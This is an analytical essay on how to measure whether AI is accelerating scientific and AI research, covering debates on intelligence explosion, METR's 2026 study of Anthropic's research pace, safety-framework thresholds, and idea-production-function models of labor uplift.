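Counting researcher equivalents assumes that research ability belongs to individual minds and can be added up. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that this is a mistake, because human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and civilization's other accumulated tools. In his view, no individual could build a mind greater than their own, though billions of people working over thousands of years might. He concluded that an AI system somewhat smarter than a person would be no better able than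 that person to build a mind greater than its own. If he is right, no single human was ever the source of scientific progress, so passing the human baseline matters much less than it seems to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet's argument depends on the premise that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilization has with great effort, and Yudkowsky thought games had already disproved it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, took three days to surpass the enormous store of knowledge people had built up about the game. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. He took this to show that human minds combine inefficiently, presumably because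 speech carries so little information.

The two examples refute the general premise, but they don't show that science works the same way. AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as its training required and get each result immediately, which is impossible in most sciences. Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so both sides in his game benefited from the civilization that Chollet had in mind. Yudkowsky also didn't expect progress to speed up as much as thought. He guessed that running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times as fast might speed up the field only 50-fold.

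In a related argument, the economist Robin Hanson criticizes the scenario in which one small team's AI becomes better at innovation than the rest of the world combined. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes the passage from his book *The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that complex systems such as brains and economies depend less on their overall design than on a large amount of capable detail. A small project would have to produce that detail faster than a whole world economy that has its own AI systems. On this view, the right baseline for a leading project is the rest of the world using AI, which is much harder to beat than the rest of the world without it.

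Hanson's supporting evidence is mixed. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that Hanson's citations were much weaker than his assertions. Hanson also said that high-level design had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research. That claim became less convincing after the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. But Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains only when training uses a lot of computing power, which fits Hanson's claim that better hardware drives better algorithms.

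MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument counts all AI systems together and doesn't need any single one to outdo the world, so neither Chollet nor Hanson gives a strong reason to reject it. Millions of AI systems doing research could also share results, specialize and criticize one another's work, as a scientific community does. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree with Chollet that human intelligence is collective, and they trace earlier leaps in intelligence to social inventions such as language, writing and law. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

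In an earlier study, Evans and colleagues found that even single reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, generate internal debates between different viewpoints, and that these debates help explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. If they are right about mixed teams, the collective baseline will be hard to use once nearly every research group includes AI, because there will be almost no purely human output left to compare AI with.

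### Papers and progress

Despite their disagreement, Chollet and Yudkowsky both thought that science had not been speeding up in recent decades. Chollet wrote that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, though he blamed bureaucracy. Testing a claim like this requires measuring what all researchers produce. Counting papers is the easiest way to do that, but it is a poor measure.

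The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they reviewed, stayed constant or slowed. For example, when Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.

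Measures of progress have problems too. One index, from Park and colleagues, counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. By that index, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is not disruptive. But MacAskill and Moorhouse use AlphaFold as an example of AI doing, in some ways, what would have taken millions of researcher-years.

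Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will widen the gap between the number of papers published and the progress science makes. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers, so when many more appear, they fall back on well-known work and new ideas are less likely to be noticed. This worry is reasonable for tools that help people write, but it applies less to AI that can also read the new papers and pick out the good ones.

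In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, announced that its computer-science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. AI had made such papers quick and easy to write, and arXiv was receiving large numbers of them. A simple count of papers would give each one as much weight as a paper reporting a new discovery.

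Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for better evidence in about 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of some 70,000 papers. The number of papers in arXiv's AI category more than quadrupled in the years leading up to June 2026, but in most other categories any acceleration was small and recent. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 were putting their names on more papers, but this increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, because teams had grown. Papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before.

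Brand also tested whether AI was improving quality. He had GPT-5.4 look for errors in 4,800 mathematical proofs, reasoning that if authors were already checking their work with AI, their proofs should contain fewer mistakes that AI could catch. The error rate had not fallen, and it may have risen in 2025. Some of the errors were in simple algebra.

These findings are evidence against a large acceleration of public science up to early 2026, but they don't show that AI is useless for research. AI's ability to check proofs doesn't help authors who never use it, and Brand suspects that slow adoption, cost and researchers' limited attention partly explain the findings. His data also leave out work that companies keep private. Brand doubts that private labs account for the missing acceleration, but the highest claims about research speed come from AI companies, and those claims can't be tested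 with arXiv data.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A famous unsolved problem avoids some of these difficulties because it is clear whether anyone has solved it. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed.

We can infer that AI did something that a whole profession had tried and failed to do. This is stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero's games because it comes from research. It also counts against the view that AI can only repeat what mathematicians already know. But people may not understand an answer even after AI has settled the question. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, used AI to help him understand the solution.

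The result doesn't show that AI has passed the civilization baseline, even within mathematics. It is one success on one problem, and people hear more about the problems AI solves than about those it fails to solve. The model also learned from mathematics that people had already published, so part of the credit belongs to them. Success in mathematics doesn't imply similar success in other sciences, since mathematicians can check an argument without running experiments and waiting for the results.

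Dividing 87 years by the time the model needed doesn't show how much faster AI was, because mathematicians didn't work on the conjecture continuously and nobody recorded how many hours they spent. More importantly, they still hadn't settled it. To know how much time AI saved, we would need to know when people would have settled the conjecture without it. The expected wait was about ten years if they had a 10% chance of settling it each year, but about a century if they had a 1% chance. We can't tell from the AI model's success which estimate is closer.

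## Measuring AI against the past pace of progress

A whole field's record shows how fast people work without AI better than a single unsolved problem does. If a field produced 10 major results a year for a decade and now produces 20, its pace has doubled. AI may not be the cause, though, since the field may also have gained researchers or better equipment.

### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses a measure that isolates the effect of AI. A company's progress multiplier is 1.5 if it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it:

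progress multiplier = pace with AI ÷ pace without AI

The multiplier compares a company's pace with AI to the same company's pace without it at the same time. Both paces include the hours researchers spend waiting for experiments, so a tool that makes coding ten times as fast might give a multiplier below two. In *AI 2027* the multiplier applies only to better algorithms, not to growth in computing power. If algorithms and computing power each normally contribute half of a company's progress, a multiplier of two makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

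People often report a different ratio, the current pace divided by the pace in some earlier period. The two are related:

current pace ÷ past pace = (multiplier now ÷ multiplier then) × (pace without AI now ÷ pace without AI then)

The last factor rises with hiring and falls as ideas get harder to find. If a field would have slowed by a quarter without AI, and AI doubles that slower pace, the field is only 1.5 times as fast as before.

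The choice of earlier period matters too. Suppose a company's test scores rose by 12 points in one year, 18 in the next and 29 in the third. The third-year gain is 1.9 times the average gain of the first two years but only 1.6 times the second-year gain.

The choice of scale also affects how much progress appears to speed up. Suppose the longest task an AI model can do grows from one hour to two in one year, and from two hours to eight in the next. The second year's gain is six times the first year's when measured in hours, but twice as large when measured in doublings. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line.

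"Without AI" also needs a definition. It could mean removing every AI tool, including the machine learning in a search engine, or only the tools released after some date. A cutoff at the end of 2022 would remove GPT-4, but one a year later would not. In either case, researchers would still study new AI models but could not use them as assistants. The table uses invented figures for a company that now makes two units of progress a month.

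| AI that researchers could use in the comparison | Progress per month | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Tools released by the end of 2022 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| Tools released by the end of 2023 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| Tools released at least a year ago | 1.60 | 1.25 |

The last baseline moves as people gain better tools. A company could score 1.25 against it every year for five years and end up three times as fast as when it started.

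Nobody can directly observe how fast science would advance without AI, so most estimates start from the past pace of progress and try to work out how much of the change since then AI caused.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed estimate of this kind is METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to thezvi, besides the interviews and staff surveys, METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, records of computing power and headcount, and what the company spent on running AI agents. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

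Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, which avoids the problem that any single test eventually becomes too easy. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so a model can get a rating even if it has taken only some of the tests.

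METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blog *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

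The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. The ratio varies this much because the strongest models pass nearly all the easy tests, so the measured distance between two of them depends heavily on how hard the analyst assumes the few remaining tests are.

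The ratio also depends on which companies are included. With all developers' models, it was 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or it may have been catching up after a slow period.

METR's overall judgment drew on interviews and confidential data as well as AECI. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

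In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had published lower estimates, with a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. The estimates don't show the pace itself rising from month to month.

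A measure of a company's own pace should include unreleased models, because its researchers use them as soon as they are available. METR dated such models by when most employees got access. An outsider who looks only at public releases would see a change in pace late or miss it.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report, lists several ways METR said its estimate could be wrong. The estimate could be too high because AECI favors tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, or because AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

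According to the translation, METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Doubling the pace would therefore probably take a large increase in some other input. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, forecasting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. The result is more informative because METR did not expect it, but that is also a reason to check it for errors.

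METR kept control of its conclusions, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence because of Anthropic's redactions. Even full disclosure might not resolve the question. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what caused the speedup would hurt the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR.

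That is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from everyone. After Anthropic declined his request for the unredacted report, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked on December 4 for a confidential copy. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he points out that a committee can examine commercially sensitive material without publishing it.

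### A jump or a faster trend

A single large improvement can look like a lasting change of pace. If scores rise 15 points a year, jump by 10 points and then return to that pace, a line drawn through the 12 months that begin with the jump will be too steep. Anthropic's scores might contain such a jump, because Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a more capable family of models, was far better than the Opus models that came before and after it.

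dprkay redrew METR's chart under several assumptions to test this. A jump at Mythos with no later change of pace did not fit well once the unreleased models were in the data. A jump followed by a faster trend did fit, with the new trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. The ratio was 1.69 if the faster trend started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, on the reasoning that researchers need time to learn to use a better model and to train the next one with it. dprkay concluded that METR was probably right about a doubling by October but that for much of 2026 the speedup was closer to 1.5.

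These lines are based on only a few models, whose scores have large margins of error. On Epoch AI's public index, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. If the two indexes have similar units, that range of about nine points is equal to more than half a year of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. dprkay also suggests that the index may produce straight lines artificially, because benchmark designers respond to new models by making harder tests.

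The choice of which models to include can also make progress appear to accelerate. A company that switches from one large update every six months to small monthly updates adds more points to a chart without necessarily improving faster. Epoch AI checks for this by repeating its analysis with only record-setting models, with only major numbered releases, and with daily values filled in between models. It then compares eight kinds of curve, from a constant rate of progress to faster forms of growth. Its broad conclusions about whether AI has accelerated were the same however it selected the data, but METR's uncertainty about the difficulty of the tests remains.

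### How much of the change AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026. Its subjective estimate was around 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project interprets this as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the earlier pace to about 1.7.

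*AI 2027*'s definition gives a slightly lower multiplier, because it compares the current pace with what the pace would be now without AI. The other causes add 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18, and 1.9 ÷ 1.18 is about 1.6. This calculation assumes that the earlier period was free of AI, but Anthropic's staff were already using AI assistants in 2024 and 2025. If those assistants had made progress 10% faster, the multiplier against no AI at all would return to about 1.7. The two corrections nearly cancel, so 1.7 is a reasonable central figure, but it depends on both the 1.9 and the 80%.

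Anthropic's employees disagreed about the 80%. Brinsa reports that one researcher described trying many more ideas because AI could quickly set up experiments that people used to skip when each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup. dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, two of whom mentioned hiring. One of the 11 favored an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

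The share might even exceed 100%. If ideas were becoming harder to find and Anthropic would have slowed down without AI, AI would have had to make up that loss before raising the pace at all. We can't use the staff's estimates of their own productivity to determine which of these possibilities is right, because the estimates don't show what the company would have achieved without AI.

### Other measures of progress

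ECI tracks how well models do on tests. Researchers inside a company can also track loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. During pretraining, the main early stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, but no model can do this on ordinary text because people's word choices are partly unpredictable.

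Loss has no pass mark and keeps falling after the model has mastered many ordinary tests. But its scale is misleading for measuring pace. The part of the loss that training can remove tends to follow a power law:

removable loss = A ÷ (effective compute)^α

Effective compute is training computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms, data and training methods. A is a constant, and α sets how quickly loss falls. Suppose α is 0.05 and a company increases its effective compute tenfold every year. Its removable loss then falls from 1.00 to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71 over three years. The yearly drops shrink even though effective compute grows at a constant rate, so it makes sense to convert loss back into effective compute before comparing one year with another. Measured in tenfold increases, a company would be progressing twice as fast if it increased effective compute 100-fold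 a year instead of tenfold.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. A company that improved only its reinforcement learning could see its ECI accelerate while the trend in its pretraining loss stayed the same. Anthropic gave METR data on both stages, so METR could check for such a mismatch.

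A third option is to count the share of research tasks that AI leads. This share is more relevant to when AI could do research alone, but research can progress at very different speeds for the same share. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, yet the company thought AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and contributed little on its own, though METR saw early signs of that changing. A measure of autonomous research would therefore have changed little in the year when AECI's growth nearly doubled.

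Conversely, AI might lead 90% of tasks without speeding up progress much if people took as long as before on the remaining 10% and everything else had to wait for them.

Tests and real assignments have already given conflicting results. Naam found that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's tasks and ECI had predicted. Naam's comparison is about OpenAI and METR's study is about Anthropic, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they show why doubling the pace of well-specified tasks may not mean doubling the pace of all of a company's work.

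Closely related indexes can seem to give conflicting results for the same model. Todd noted that outside analysts thought Mythos was on the existing ECI trend, while on Anthropic's version it appeared to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader objected that both calculations used the same scores from Anthropic. If so, the results differed because of where the analysts drew the trend line.

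Revenue is easy to count but further removed from research. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could happen without any single company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If two companies start with 90% and 10% of revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. An index of several developers' AI models can accelerate for the same reason when a faster-moving company takes the lead.

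Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR have looked instead at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are closer to what people want from science than test scores are. But the records exclude work that companies keep secret, and someone has to decide how much each discovery is worth.

No single measure can replace the others. The data METR requested from Anthropic are a fair list of what a developer should track: training efficiency, test scores, spending on agents, headcount, who or what contributed to each advance, and how often AI completes research on its own. Spending and autonomy may change before test scores do, which would make them useful for early warning. Test scores are better for confirming that the extra research had an effect.

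### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers use some of these measures as thresholds for deciding when they need stronger safeguards. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. A test of whether AI can replace a researcher would not detect that acceleration, so the thresholds should include a measure of pace.

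Tests on individual tasks have also become less informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the best models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold for a dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of past progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 each use more than one baseline.

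| Framework and level | What crosses the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate | Past pace |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024 | One researcher with 2024 tools |
| OpenAI, Critical, early indicator | An AI research scientist with superhuman ability | Human researchers |
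| OpenAI, Critical, late indicator | A new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Past pace |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Past pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | One research team |

One AI system could therefore meet some thresholds and not others. If AI doubled a company's pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, which gives no number, but it would fall far short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level. A system might also meet OpenAI's High level without accelerating overall progress, if each researcher found it as useful as an experienced engineer but a shortage of computing power held progress back.

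The disagreement about whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold began with the August risk report. The company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR also reviewed, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, according to Brinsa. He reports that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report's data that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

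METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading her colleagues' November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

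Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two baselines. Benzinga's account of the August report compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, while the policy uses past rates of progress. On METR's figures for October, research was about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast by the first comparison and 1.9 times as fast by the second. Anthropic could be right that AI had not doubled its research speed even if its total pace had reached twice the earlier rate.

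The line is also harder to reach than METR's ratio suggests, because it is based on the "fastest sustained rate." METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its average from an earlier period that may have been unusually slow. A comparison with the fastest part of that period would give a ratio below 1.9. However, METR's interval extends to 2.8, and some of its evidence pointed to further acceleration.

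The public evidence does not establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the estimate of 1.9 is much too close to rule that out. An early-warning threshold should prompt action before the company is certain, and with this much error in the estimate, it is sensible to act as though Anthropic has crossed it. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands under the policy.

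## Converting researcher speed-ups into faster progress

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with AI, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because researchers' labor is only one input to progress. Economists have a standard formula for how the inputs combine, which can convert a gain in researchers' productivity into a pace of progress, or the reverse.

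### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the speed at which a field advances, based on the labor and equipment it uses and how much it has already discovered. The economist Charles Jones proposed a widely used version in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With experiments included, a simple version is:

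growth rate of A = c × L^w × E^(1−w) ÷ A^β

- A is what the field has achieved so far. For AI software, it is efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given ability. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
- L is research labor, after a deduction for researchers who duplicate one another's work.
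- E is the computing power available for experiments. In another science it could be laboratories or telescopes.
- w is the weight on labor, between 0 and 1.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

Research effort is L^w × E^(1−w), where L is labor and E is experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles effort. If w is one half, doubling labor alone raises effort by only 41%, and doubling effort through labor alone requires four times the labor.

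This way of combining inputs is called Cobb-Douglas, and Kwa used the same form to combine coding with the rest of a researcher's job. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats it as the middle case between one where labor and computing power can largely replace each other and one where more of either is of little use without more of the other. The paper's data did not settle which case describes AI research.

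The last term, A^β, distinguishes the formula from one for a factory. If β is zero, a fixed research staff with fixed equipment can keep a field growing by a fixed percentage each year. If β is above zero, the field's percentage growth shrinks each year with the same staff and equipment, and steady growth requires more and more research effort.

### Ideas get harder to find

Many economic models assume that β is zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by dividing growth rates by the number of researchers, a ratio called research productivity. If β were zero, the ratio would stay constant.

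"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell in almost every area it examined. Its best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density grew at a steady 35% or so a year for nearly half a century, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and by a similar amount for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies in the paper's sample.

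Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. Effort rose 23-fold over the period, while productivity growth slowed. This suggests that inventing new technologies has not kept research as a whole equally productive as easy improvements to each existing technology run out.

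The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the word "harder", because the claim that ideas are getting harder to find depends on counting an idea as a percentage improvement. If people counted each extra transistor equally, later researchers would look far more productive than earlier ones. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Percentages are more useful for AI because forecasters also measure AI software progress by the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

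The size of β matters a great deal for AI, but there is little evidence on it. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. That implies a β of about 1, so each doubling of efficiency halves research productivity. In chips, each doubling of density reduced research productivity by only about 13%. But the effort figure is rough, based on growth in staff and chips, and another estimate they cite has software efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make β about one half.

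### From faster progress to labor uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and works backward to the labor uplift that would explain it.

She first separates effective compute into software and training computing power. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, threefold from software and threefold from larger training runs. Doubling the pace means fitting two years' growth, or 81-fold, into one year. If training runs still grow only threefold, software must improve 27-fold. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so software must progress three times as fast to double the overall pace.

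More generally, let s be the share of progress that used to come from software. To double total progress while the contribution from computing power stays the same, software must go faster by a factor of:

(1 + s) ÷ s

This is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She then widens the range to 2–3, because METR's doubling might be an overestimate and AI may not have caused all of it.

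To convert software progress into labor, Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important, which makes w one half. Without extra computing power, the labor uplift must be the square of the increase in software progress, so a two- to threefold increase requires a labor uplift of between 4 and 9.

Finally, she allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Growth in staff and computing power was enough to offset this at the old pace but is not enough at the new one, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the pace steady. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months of faster progress might be about 10, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

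The idea production function shows how uncertain this last step is. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, β is 1, and software suddenly starts to progress twice as fast. The uplift needed is 4 at first. After three months, efficiency is 1.32 times what it would have been at the old pace, so the same rate of progress takes 1.32 times as much research effort. Staying at double speed now takes 2 × 1.32, or about 2.6, times the original effort, and therefore about 7 times the labor. After six months it takes 12 times the labor. If software instead progresses three times as fast, the uplift needed is 9 at first, 27 after three months and 81 after six.

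A figure of 10 therefore fits best if the acceleration in software was near the bottom of Cotra's range or began only recently. It also fits if ideas run out more slowly. With a β of one half, the necessary uplift takes twice as long to reach each of these levels.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. They would think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

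### From labor uplift to faster progress

The same calculation can start from the labor uplift. Ryan Greenblatt gave a rough rule for it in 2024, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He defined a labor acceleration of, say, 10 as AI assistance that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run ten times faster with only the AI available in January 2023. As a starting guess, he suggested taking the square root of the labor uplift to get the speed of software progress. He also assumed that software supplied two-fifths of all AI progress:

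overall pace = 0.4 × √(labor uplift) + 0.6

The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so a 12-fold uplift makes software progress 3.5 times as fast. The overall pace is then 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6, or about 2.

Anthropic's staff could be right that they were 12 times as productive even though the company was progressing only twice as fast. An ordinary shortage of computing power for experiments could explain the gap, without any hidden failure that wasted most of the extra work.

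However, the agreement between Cotra's and Greenblatt's figures is weak evidence that they are accurate. Both calculations use the same assumption about labor and experiments in opposite directions, with Cotra squaring and Greenblatt taking a square root, so an error in the assumption would affect both. The calculations also aren't independent, because Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modeling.

The two calculations also use different baselines. Greenblatt's rule compares a company's pace with what it would achieve at that moment without AI, so it doesn't account for the easy ideas that faster progress has already used up. Cotra's figure of 10 does, because she starts from a comparison with the past. If she had used Greenblatt's software share of 0.4, she would have needed an uplift of about 12 before allowing for harder ideas, and more after.

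Greenblatt's own estimates vary too. In the same 2024 post, he used a separate estimate of how much a shortage of computing power would slow research, and guessed that a tenfold labor uplift would make overall progress about 3.2 times as fast. The square-root rule gives only 1.9 for the same uplift. If his guess is closer to the truth, an uplift of 12 should have far more than doubled the pace of progress.

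By April 2026 he considered his older modeling out of date. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he raises the labor uplift to the power 0.55 to get the software speed-up and assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from software. With these values, an uplift of 12 makes software progress 3.9 times as fast and overall progress 2.9 times as fast. An uplift of about 5.3 doubles the overall pace.

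The newer rule can still fit METR's estimate if staff overrate their productivity. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, while Greenblatt's low-confidence guess was about 1.55. If the October figure of 12 was too high by the same factor, the true uplift was about 4.7, and his newer rule gives an overall pace of 1.9. The old values give almost the same result if the self-report is accurate, so knowing that progress has doubled doesn't tell us which combination is correct.

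How to use the staff's figure of 12 also depends on what they meant by it. Redwood Research distinguishes two measures. Serial labor acceleration is how much faster every employee would have to be at everything to match the benefit of AI. The other measure is how much longer this week's tasks would have taken without AI. Only the first can be used directly in these formulas, because the second also counts tasks that were never worth doing by hand.

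### Which assumption matters most

The table shows the labor uplift needed to double overall progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, the range that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible.

| Software's share of progress (s) | Weight on labor 0.3 | Weight on labor 0.5 | Weight on labor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 65 times | 12 times | 6.0 times |
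| One half | 39 times | 9 times | 4.8 times |
| Two-thirds | 21 times | 6.3 times | 3.7 times |

The weight on labor matters much more than the software share, s. Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the necessary uplift eightfold when s is one half, while lowering s from two-thirds to 0.4 only doubles it when the weight is one half. The weight also matters more when calculating the overall pace from a given uplift. If s is one half, an uplift of 12 gives an overall pace of 1.6 to 3.3, depending on the weight.

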